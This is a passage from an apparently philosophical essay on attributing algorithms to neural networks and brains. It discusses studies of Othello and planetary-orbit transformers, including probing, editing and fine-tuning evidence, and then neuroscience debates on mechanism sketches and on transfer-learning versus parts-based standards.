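A manifold limits which patterns of activity occur easily, but it is not an algorithm, because it doesn't specify the order of operations or what any pattern represents. Any layer that encodes 2x also encodes x+1, so an experimenter could show that a network learns tasks quickly when they use its existing patterns and slowly when they need new ones, and still not know whether the network doubles or adds first. To learn something about the monkeys' algorithms, researchers would need two mappings that both fit the manifold, and two candidate algorithms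 that imply different answers about which mapping is easier to learn.

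## Conflicting verdicts on models of games and orbits

Whether internal parts or transfer makes an attribution true matters in practice, because the two can point to different algorithms. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence on transformers trained on a board game or on the paths of planets, and have drawn opposite conclusions. Those who examined the activity inside such networks found representations of the board state and the force of gravity, but those who fine-tuned them concluded that the networks had not learned to rely on either.

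### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to predict legal moves. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it could have done this by using superficial statistics of the lists or by keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues found that they could decode the whole board from the network's activity. When they edited the activity to change the decoded board, for instance by flipping one disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the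 edited board rather than the real one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the decoders were non-linear, so they might have computed the board state themselves. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that a linear decoder is enough if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. As with modular multiplication, the structure was easier to find once researchers tried the right coordinates.

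*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the editing experiment using a linear decoder, which has a set of weights for each possible state of each square, such as "mine" on a particular corner. Those weights define a direction in the space of the network's activity, and the experimenter adds a multiple of that direction at every layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that editing one layer may not be enough because the network builds up its board over several layers while also using it. An interchange intervention would copy a state that a real game had produced, but here the experimenter chooses the size of the change, and *MetaOthello* acknowledges that editing every layer may make the change too large.

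Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features for the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the original experiments. The similarity does make it less likely that the board features were a peculiarity of one network. But the editing experiments are better evidence that a network uses these features, because editing them changed its moves.

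By the parts-based standard, the Othello network has a part for at least one step of an algorithm, working out the board before choosing a move. The experiments do not show how it works out the board, but a 2024 analysis found that an Othello network used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, rather than one general procedure.

### Fine-tuning on random labels

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested such networks in another way. They define a world model as a rule that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Someone who understands the game knows that two lists of moves leading to the same board are equivalent for many purposes.

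Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures this understanding by what a network learns from a little data. The experimenter gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. The copy then predicts labels for other lists. The experimenter repeats this with 100 sets of random labels. Because the labels are random, predictions about new boards can't be scored for accuracy. But if the network relies on the board, each copy should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same board.

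Vafa and colleagues calculate two scores. R-IB measures whether the network respects states. It is the proportion of input pairs with the same state that get the same prediction. D-IB measures whether the network distinguishes states. It is the proportion of input pairs with different states that get different predictions.

Another of their test problems gives a small example. An agent starts at position 1 on a line and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay (S). The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, while RR and RSR both end at position 3. The table shows the predictions of an imaginary network after fine-tuning on four sets of labels.

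| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | R | RLR | RR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This network treats RR as if it ended at position 2. Two pairs of sequences have the same position, which makes eight comparisons over the four rows. The predictions match in six of them, so R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs have different positions, which makes 16 comparisons. The predictions differ in four of them, so D-IB is 0.25.

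A network that always based its labels on position would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because the random labels of two positions match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, the imaginary network gets 0.5 on both. Either score is easy to maximise by itself, because a network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB, and one that guessed separately for each input would have a perfect D-IB.

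### The Othello scores

Vafa and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games. After training, its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then compared it with a transformer of the same design that started fine-tuning from random weights.

| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to play had almost no effect on the first score and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks like this one don't use the board as a guide when they learn new tasks. The result was less stark for the four other types of network they tried, where training lowered D-IB but raised R-IB, for example from 0.303 to 0.682 in a type called Mamba.

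Vafa and colleagues also looked for what the networks rely on instead. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves puts little pressure on it to tell such boards apart. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network showed a gap in this direction. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

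This explanation is plausible but only partial. If the transformer had relied on legal moves alone, its score for boards with the same legal moves would have been zero.

D-IB is also a strange test for a network that stores the board square by square. If two boards differ in only one disc, a network that has learned from 100 examples how much weight to give each square will usually predict the same label for both. Its D-IB will be low even though it uses only the board. This is likely with the test positions, because they all come from openings that reach the same board after ten moves, and many of them share discs. Assigning labels at random treats each board as a single unstructured item, the simplification that Chalmers rejected in his account of implementation.

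This objection does not apply to R-IB. A network that used only the board would give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, so a score of 0.703 suggests that the fine-tuned transformer also used something about the order of the moves. This is compatible with Li's discovery, because a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves while also keeping a record of the moves, and fine-tuning can draw on either.

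The scores also depend on how much data the experimenter uses for fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning examples | R-IB of trained transformer | D-IB of trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

With more examples, the network distinguishes boards better but treats equivalent lists of moves less similarly. Vafa and colleagues don't report scores for untrained networks at the other two settings, so we can't tell whether learning to play would still appear to give no benefit there.

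### When training on the game helps

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues gives a different impression. They fine-tuned the same kinds of network on three simple questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge.

| Question | Accuracy of untrained transformer | Accuracy of trained transformer |
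|---|---|---|
| More discs overall | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The answers to all three questions depend only on the board, and the transformer that had learned to play did better on each. It made less than a fifth as many mistakes on the first. So game training helped the transformer learn about the board, although it hadn't improved either of its scores on the inductive bias probe.

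Vafa and colleagues present these results as support for their probe, saying that networks with better scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into a ratio, R-IB divided by (1 minus D-IB), and report that it correlates with accuracy on the three questions at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. But they print these correlations without signs. Recalculating them from the numbers in the paper gives the same sizes with a minus sign, so across the ten networks a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. An untrained network with a D-IB of 0.990 exaggerates this because its ratio is very large, but the correlations stay negative without it. The ratio was therefore a poor guide to how well these networks learned about the board.

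### Why the two verdicts can both be true

The inductive bias probe and Morrison's test both involve fine-tuning a network and drawing conclusions from what it learns. But Morrison measures how quickly a network learns a task, whereas the probe measures how it generalizes from a small amount of data. The three questions about the board are closer to Morrison's test, although Vafa and colleagues reported accuracy rather than speed.

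The probe also tests for a world model rather than a sequence of steps. One network might update its board after every move, while another recomputes the whole board from the list of moves each time. These are different algorithms, but both networks could get perfect scores. Vafa and colleagues count it as an advantage that their probe is unaffected by differences such as whether a network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" or as black and white. However, the probe also does not show how a network reaches a state, which limits its use for identifying algorithms, and it could not distinguish computing 2x+2 from computing 2(x+1).

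So a low score doesn't contradict the claim that an Othello network has a part for the board. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes in a dataset and returns a function, so their conclusion is about the network together with the fine-tuning procedure, while Li's experiments were about how a fixed network chooses its moves. Morrison's 2024 definition depends on learning speed, so someone who accepts it couldn't simply adopt the probe's result either.

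The two groups also studied different networks, which could partly explain their disagreement. Vafa and colleagues trained their own network and don't report decoding or editing the board in its frozen activity, and Li's team worked before the probe existed. A fair comparison would run both tests on the same network, and later work on planetary orbits comes closer to that.

### Predicting planets without Newton

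Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

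They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces, and many of the forces it predicted pointed the wrong way.

According to Newton, the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r², where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this strength on thousands of solar systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different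 formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple comparison program with access to the true states, symbolic regression produced Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The samples, which they call galaxies, were random selections from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one set of test systems. That network computes a single function, so the five formulas can't all be its law. More likely, its predictions follow no short formula and the search finds a different bad fit each time. The result still shows that the network predicted the force badly.

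A smaller experiment shows why bad predictions don't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and a few values of the force, without identifying them as forces. The models mostly filled in the missing values poorly. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text, but they failed to apply it here.

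### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the network had learned about force and that fine-tuning damaged what it had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in unfamiliar solar systems.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
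| Linear decoder on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear decoder on the frozen network's activity | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning greatly changed the activity in the network's deeper layers, and the neurons that changed most carried less information about a planet's speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data. Every orbit in it was around a star of the same mass, so the network could reduce its errors with shortcuts that failed on other data.

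They also found the opposite problem in a network trained on simulated supernovae. The network predicted them poorly, and a linear decoder could recover almost no information about the total internal energy from its activity. Full fine-tuning nevertheless produced predictions with a correlation of 0.71. Fine-tuning can therefore hide what a network has learned or teach it something new, and either would mislead a researcher who uses transfer as evidence of internal parts.

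The reply is more convincing as a criticism of the fine-tuning test than as evidence that the network uses Newton's law. Internò and colleagues relied on decoding and didn't change the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Some success at decoding was also to be expected. The next position of a planet is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

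so a network that predicts the next position very accurately has the information needed to work out the acceleration, and force is acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. The much lower score for the raw positions does show that the network had made the force easier to read. It doesn't show that the network calculated the force in order to predict the position.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that a network's earlier training affects its performance after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply overwrite what the network knew. They trained transformers of about the same size on orbits in several ways, then fine-tuned each on 25 force values per orbit for 1,000 steps. They scored how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no match on average. An ordinary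 transformer scored 0.337, while one that predicted positions relative to the star and also learned how its own internal state should change as a planet moved scored 0.544.

So the result of fine-tuning partly reflects the original network, although this comparison rests on a single training run of each kind. The network that forecast ordinary orbits best was not the one that learned forces best, which agrees with Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network can predict well without transferring well.

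### From a failed transfer test to a search for parts

The orbit result also led Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) to look inside the transformer. In *From Kepler to Newton*, they asked why it had failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, and began with the network that Vafa and colleagues had released.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of adjustable numbers. These started out random, so neighbouring bins were initially as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that training had only partly corrected this. The best linear decoder for a coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. They call this a "deal breaker", since a network without an accurate map can't work out distances. That seems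 too strong, because they examined only the lists of numbers at the network's input, and a network that predicts positions so well must locate the planets accurately at some later stage. Internò and colleagues found the force easiest to decode in the deeper layers.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to make the transformers more robust. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use. Newton's method needs only the last two, because these give the planet's position and roughly its velocity. Kepler's method fits an ellipse to the whole path so far and continues along it.

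The two methods can give the same answer by different steps. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, with units in which its acceleration is also 1 and a time step of 0.2. Its previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and its current one is (1, 0). In the Newtonian calculation, the acceleration points towards the star, so the next position is

2 × (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + 0.04 × (−1, 0) = (0.980, 0.199).

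In the Keplerian one, the earlier positions show that the planet moves 0.2 radians per step around a circle of radius 1, which also gives (0.980, 0.199).

Linear decoders found a difference inside the networks. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with a short memory represented the force almost perfectly, and those with a long memory represented the ellipse almost perfectly. The long-memory networks also made better long-range predictions, so Newton's method was not the better choice for the task they were trained on.

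Here, a disappointing transfer result led researchers to discover internal parts. This supports the intermediate position, that transfer can guide researchers to where a search might succeed. But it guided them only loosely, since Liu and colleagues found clear counterparts to the force in new networks with different inputs and a much shorter memory, not in the network that had failed the test. They also relied on decoding, which recovered even the quantity that a network supposedly doesn't use with an R² of 0.9, so both kinds of network contain a lot of information about each method.

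Researchers could test these attributions by editing the force represented in a short-memory network, as Li and colleagues edited the board represented in an Othello network, and checking whether the predicted path bends more sharply. The same networks would suit Morrison's method. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, a network that computes forces would have to change one rule, while a network that fits ellipses would need a new kind of curve. If the task were predicting a planet's position half an orbit ahead, the ellipse-fitting network should adapt more easily, because it already has the whole path. The difference in memory could affect learning speed by itself, so researchers would also need networks with the same memory that represented different quantities.

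## Consequences for cognitive science and neuroscience

Researchers can copy a transformer, edit its activity and retrain it repeatedly, but cognitive scientists have far less access to the brains they attribute algorithms to. They explain planning by tree search, which looks ahead through branching sequences of actions; exploration by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the value of an action after each reward; and categorisation by Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. People invented many of these procedures as aids to thought or as instructions for machines. Claude Shannon, for example, described tree search in 1950 as a way to play chess. Morrison and colleagues call it a "bold conjecture" that the same procedures explain how minds work.

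Neuroscience supports the conjecture better in some areas than in others. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, recordings from dopamine neurons helped show that the brain uses one form of reinforcement learning. In vision, by contrast, researchers don't know the algorithm and often don't even know what task it performs. Many other claims that the brain implements a particular algorithm rest mainly on behaviour, so whether they hold up depends on how we interpret a failure to find the algorithm's parts.

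### Sketches for neuroscience to complete

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. Mental addition, for instance, might consist of remembering digits, adding a column and carrying. Philosophers call this functional analysis. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a mechanistic explanation also covers a system's parts, what they do, and how their arrangement in space and time produces the system's behaviour.

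Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that omits some of the structure. Once neuroscientists fill it in, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychology is not autonomous, because it describes aspects of the same mechanisms as neuroscience.

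Saul Sternberg's 1969 memory experiment, which Rumana (2025) discusses in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, is a useful test of this view. Participants saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. With a list of four, someone who stops at the first match makes 2.5 comparisons on average when the number is there and four when it isn't. Someone who always checks the whole list makes four either way. Participants took equally long whether or not the number was there, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list.

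The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argues that this explains why people weren't faster when the number was on the list, and that adding details about neurons would not improve the explanation. Rumana accepts the point for comparisons of this kind. But Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right about explanations of why one person gave one answer, because a complete explanation of that includes everything that made a difference to the answer.

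Shapiro's objection concerns what an explanation may leave out, so Sternberg's conclusion would still be false if the brain never compared the items one at a time. A brain could compare the test number with every item on the list at once, taking longer for longer lists, and produce the same response times. On the parts-based standard, a psychologist can propose an algorithm without knowing where in the brain its steps occur, but the proposal is false if nothing in the brain corresponds to those steps.

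Failing to find an algorithm's parts in a brain is stronger evidence against the algorithm when the search was more likely to find them. Suppose a psychologist gives even odds that a brain has parts for tree search. A failed search should lower her estimate to about 9% if the search would find such parts nine times out of ten when they exist, but only to 44% if it would find them one time in five. Most searches in brains sample a tiny fraction of the neurons, so repeated failures with the same method are weaker evidence than a single failure with a much better one.

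The definition of a part also matters. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, reports that Craver requires real parts to have a stable cluster of properties, show up robustly in experiments, be usable for interventions and be physiologically plausible. These criteria are stricter than Morrison and colleagues' broad definition. But Piccinini and Craver also accept that the neural basis of a psychological component might be too diffuse to localise. Anyone who accepts both the criteria and this possibility has to say when a diffuse pattern is still a real part.

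Barberis objects that a sketch isn't always a defective explanation. Scientists often have to trade precision for generality, since a model with every detail of one brain will fit few others. If mechanists value generality, they should accept that a psychological model without neural detail can be a good explanation. If they don't value it, then psychologists and mechanists have different aims, and functional analysis isn't a kind of mechanistic explanation. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) adds that psychological and neural models use different basic concepts, account for different experimental phenomena and are tested differently, so they may not fit together neatly.

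These objections support psychologists who leave neurons out of their models, but they don't support a model whose steps have no counterpart in the brain, which the transfer-learning standard allows.

### Algorithms without matching parts

Suppose a rat has learned to find food in a maze by turning left at three junctions, and the food then moves to a place the rat has already visited. If the rat plans by tree search, it needs to learn only the food's new location, whereas if it has stored a separate habit for each junction, it may have to learn three new turns. By the transfer-learning standard, a rat that adjusted quickly to this and many similar changes would count as using tree search, even if nothing in its brain represented the junctions ahead.

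Morrison and colleagues say that this would require rethinking how cognitive science relates to systems neuroscience, the study of how networks of neurons produce behaviour. Neuroscientists would explain why the rat learns some tasks more easily than others, instead of testing an algorithm mainly by looking for its steps. How easily the rat learns a task depends on its wiring and on plasticity, the ways experience changes the connections between neurons. The rules of plasticity would then help determine which algorithm the rat uses, rather than being a separate subject.

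The transfer-learning account is attractive for cognitive science because many of the field's algorithms could be true of brains even if researchers never find the corresponding internal parts. The drawback, as with artificial networks, is that "the rat turned right because it looked ahead" would no longer imply that the rat looked ahead before it turned.

### Fictions and ideal solutions

Other philosophers and scientists respond to the missing parts by giving up the claim that brains carry out these algorithms. Some compare the algorithms to Ptolemy's astronomy and treat them as useful fictions. Morrison and colleagues attribute this view to Patricia Churchland (1986), Paul Churchland (1989) and William Ramsey (2007).

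The comparison suggests how to test this view. Ptolemy's model predicted the planets' positions fairly well, but it implied that Venus would never look full, and Galileo's telescope showed that it does. An algorithm that fits only the behaviour it was designed to fit could easily be such a fiction. If it also predicts how an animal adapts to new tasks, behaves after damage and reacts when an experimenter changes a neural state, there seems to be little reason to call it a fiction.

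According to Morrison and colleagues, these critics prefer to describe neural processes with other frameworks, such as dynamical systems theory, which uses equations to model how activity changes over time. But algorithmic and dynamical descriptions can both be true of the same circuit. For example, the bump of activity in the fly's compass obeys such equations, and its movement around the ring tracks the fly's heading.

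A different response is that an algorithm describes the ideal solution to a problem without describing the process that reaches it. Morrison and colleagues cite Griffiths, Chater and others (2010) for this view of Bayesian models. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) develop a related view of symbolic systems such as logic and grammar. They compare two explanations of bird flight, one that uses aerodynamics to explain why wings produce lift and another that describes how feathers, muscles and bones work together. In Marr's terms, Bayes' rule can be either a statement of the best possible inference or a hypothesis about the steps people go through.

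Someone who treats Bayes' rule as an ideal is not saying anything false about the brain, whereas a fictionalist thinks the psychologist is. If the rule is an ideal, finding no parts of the brain that correspond to it would not count against the model, because the model didn't predict any.

Psychologists used to argue that people must manipulate symbols because they combine familiar ideas in new ways and produce sentences they have never heard. Language models now do much the same. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude from this that such abilities no longer show that human thought is symbolic at the level of algorithms. They think symbolic systems remain useful for describing the problems that minds solve, partly because the networks acquire these abilities from data that symbolic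 systems generated, such as language and computer code.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this inference. A network without built-in symbols might have learned to carry out a symbolic algorithm, as the network that solved Premack's same-or-different task apparently did. Its success would then not be evidence against symbolic algorithms in people. They therefore call for more research on the insides of networks and a better philosophical account of when one type of system implements another. They thus postpone the choice between the parts-based and transfer-learning standards, which anyone who wants to know how people reach near-ideal answers still has to make.

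### Explaining how a brain learns to work

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that trained networks have the kind of short description other researchers are looking for. Engineers need fewer than 100 lines of code, all of which they can explain, to build a network that learns to recognise objects. But nobody can explain how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

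Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to summarise because their weights store facts about a complicated world. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them, and that a famous song is about red ones, but nobody could derive these facts from a principle. Lillicrap and Kording expect brains to be at least as hard to summarise as networks. They recommend that neuroscientists study anatomy, development and learning rules, whose complexity is limited because genes have to specify them.

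They also reject the comparison with gases that Morrison uses to defend high-level descriptions. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, and its connections may reflect experiences as far back as birth.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument works against a short description that would perform as well as the brain does, but an algorithm need not account for all of that performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at Go, looks ahead through possible moves with a search procedure that engineers can state briefly, and judges positions with networks that nobody can summarise. Lillicrap and Kording themselves list the search procedure among the things that are easy to express. A brain could likewise run a simple search over knowledge that nobody can summarise. In that case "it uses tree search" would be true and informative,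 though far from a complete account.

Like Morrison, Lillicrap and Kording want neuroscientists to pay more attention to learning. But Morrison uses learning to identify the algorithm of a trained system, while they would explain the system by how it came to be and, at least for now, do without such an algorithm.

### Two monkeys and a crow

A thought experiment shows where these views differ. Two monkeys and a crow each see a target x centimetres from the centre of a screen and must move a lever 2x+2 centimetres to earn a reward. All three perform the task perfectly.

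The monkeys have the same wiring but differ in plasticity. In both, one group of neurons doubles the distance and another adds 2 to the result. In monkey A, each group's connections change separately, so it learns 4x+2 faster than 4x+4. In monkey B, a chemical signal links the two groups, so whenever the multiplier grows, the added constant grows in proportion, and it learns 4x+4 faster. The crow has monkey A's plasticity but different wiring, which adds 1 to the distance and then doubles the sum. It learns every new task at the same speed as monkey B.

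| View | Monkey A | Monkey B | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts-based standard | 2x+2 | 2x+2 | 2(x+1) |
| Transfer-learning standard | 2x+2 | 2(x+1) | 2(x+1) |
| Useful fiction | no real algorithm | no real algorithm | no real algorithm |
| Ideal solution | the function they share | the function they share | the function they share |
| Learning rules and development | monkey wiring, separate plasticity | monkey wiring, linked plasticity | crow wiring, separate plasticity |

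The two monkeys share an algorithm under the parts-based standard, and the crow has a different one. Under the transfer-learning standard, monkey B shares its algorithm with the crow and not with the other monkey. Someone who treats transfer only as evidence of parts would accept the parts-based answer here and consider monkey B's learning speeds misleading.

The example bears on multiple realisability, the idea that different physical structures can have the same psychological property. Philosophers have long used this idea to defend the independence of psychology. If crows and monkeys can both plan, a theory of planning need not mention monkey neurons. Morrison and colleagues see it as an advantage of algorithms that algorithms might reveal similarities between species with different brains, and differences between members of one species.

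The parts-based standard also allows much of this. Barberis notes that mechanists accept multiple realisability. A crow whose neurons doubled the distance and then added 2 would share the monkeys' algorithm, even if its cells and anatomy were very different, because only the organisation of the steps has to match. The transfer-learning standard doesn't require even that, as long as the learning speeds agree.

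The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a reason for caution about such broad categories. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are similarly tough. Kim argued that findings about one need not hold for the other, because the two have different causal powers. The same is true of monkey B and the crow. Suppose an injury halves each animal's multiplier. Both monkeys will now move the lever x+2 centimetres and the crow x+1, so for a target at 4 the monkeys reach 6 and the crow reaches 5. A researcher who had studied learning and damage only in the crow would correctly predict how monkey B learns, but not how the injury affects it.

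A psychologist could use the parts-based grouping to predict which animals will respond alike to injury, and the transfer-learning grouping to predict which will respond alike to retraining. Reporting both would be reasonable, but calling the transfer-learning grouping an algorithm encourages people to use it to predict the effects of injury.

### Reading algorithms from single neurons

Neuroscientists have to infer which part of an algorithm, such as multiplication, a group of neurons carries out. Whittington and Dorrell argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that biology makes this easier than it is in many artificial networks, because neurons cannot fire at negative rates and firing uses energy. They claim that these two constraints, together with the demands of a task, often push a brain towards a code in which single neurons represent meaningful quantities.

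For example, two neurons might have to encode two independent quantities, a and b, each of which ranges evenly from −1 to 1. If each neuron encodes one quantity, a baseline of 1 keeps the firing rates, a+1 and b+1, from falling below zero. If the neurons instead encode the mixtures (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2, which can go as low as −1.41, each needs a baseline of 1.41. The mixed code carries the same information but requires 41% more firing on average.

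A brain that saves energy should therefore avoid the kind of rotation that kept a search of single neurons from finding p and q in the earlier example. But the saving depends on the inputs. If extreme values of a and b never occurred together, the mixed code could work with a lower baseline and might not use any extra energy.

The paper also describes a task in which the network's neurons show how it solves the problem. The network has to compute XOR from two inputs, but a third input also indicates the answer, by a margin that can be large or small. When the margin is large, the network relies on the third input and needs two hidden neurons. When the margin is small, it uses four, one for each combination of the other two inputs. Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, explained the switch as the network settling on whichever solution it learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that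 the difference in energy use between the two solutions would produce the same switch.

This favours the parts-based standard in brains, because it gives neuroscientists a reason to expect legible parts. It would not help distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), whose intermediate values, 2x and x+1, differ only in scale and baseline. If firing takes a lot of energy, a brain should cut the baseline as low as it can and let later neurons restore the constant, so neurons for 2x and x+1 would look alike.

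Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". They also reluctantly guess that plasticity rules matter little to which algorithm a brain uses. On the transfer-learning standard, this can't be right for monkey B, because only its plasticity distinguishes its algorithm from monkey A's. But they are asking which procedure a brain settles on, and they leave synaptic learning aside. If they are right, animals with different plasticity will often end up with the same circuits, and the two standards will give different answers about brains more often.

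### What a test in animals would need

The algebra experiment would be harder to repeat with real monkeys because a monkey's brain can't be reset between tasks, whereas each network could start every new task from the same weights. After learning 4x+2, a monkey would start 4x+4 with a changed brain. Retraining it on 2x+2 would restore its answers but not necessarily its synapses.

Giving each task to a different group of monkeys avoids this but hides individual differences. Comparing group averages would probably have missed the minority of networks that favoured 2x+2. A better compromise might be to test each monkey on both tasks in short sessions, return to 2x+2 between them, and vary the task order across monkeys.

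An animal's prior experience is harder to control than a network's, because the experimenter can choose the network's whole history. Laboratory monkeys often take part in several studies, and a monkey that once used a lever with a different scale may find 4x+4 easy for that reason alone. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* is a good model because its two macaques had never seen the task or its images, and the researchers recorded neural activity from the first session. The monkeys learned which combinations of colour and shape predicted a reward. The researchers then used a second set of images to test whether the rule carried over.

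Motivation and attention can affect which task a monkey learns faster, as well as how fast it learns overall. In the lever task, the monkey must always aim two centimetres further to the right for 4x+4 than for 4x+2, which takes more effort for targets on that side. Its first attempts also miss by more, with an initial mean squared error of 54 on 4x+4 and 30 on 4x+2 for targets 1 to 4 centimetres to the right of centre. More misses mean fewer rewards, and a discouraged monkey may learn slowly whatever its algorithm. Using targets on both sides of the centre brings the errors to 34 and 30. The experimenter could also match the reward rates, alternate the tasks within a day so that tiredness affects both, and track the monkey's eyes to check that it looks at the targets equally often in both tasks.

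The largest recent study of this kind shows what researchers can now measure, although it did not test transfer. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three monkeys that had learned to recognise eight objects with three that had not. The trained monkeys already knew the format of the task, but their scores started near chance and rose from 0.50 to 2.82, on a scale where 0 means guessing. This suggests that they were learning about the objects rather than the format. The researchers recorded activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition, while both groups passively viewed the images without performing the task.

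A linear decoder identified the objects better from the trained monkeys' IT cortex than from the untrained monkeys', scoring 3.31 against 2.70. That difference is only about a quarter of the improvement in the monkeys' own performance. With enough recording sites, a decoder could match the trained monkeys' choices even from the untrained monkeys' recordings. This is a clear biological case of information that a decoder can find but the animal has not yet learned to use. Kar told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that much of what happens between IT cortex and the final choice must also change during learning.

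Sörensen and colleagues then trained 660 versions of artificial networks on the same objects. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys, and 59 of those also matched all three measures of change in IT cortex. These 59 best predicted changes in IT cortex that the researchers had not used to select them, such as better information about an object's position and size.

The match supports the idea that learning in the brain adjusts many stages together to improve performance. It doesn't identify the brain's learning rule, because all three training methods in the study used gradient descent and produced matching networks at similar rates. Applying the transfer-learning standard requires knowing that rule, or at least its effects on new tasks. The researchers ask whether their successful networks solve the problem in the same way or the measurements are too coarse to tell the solutions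 apart.

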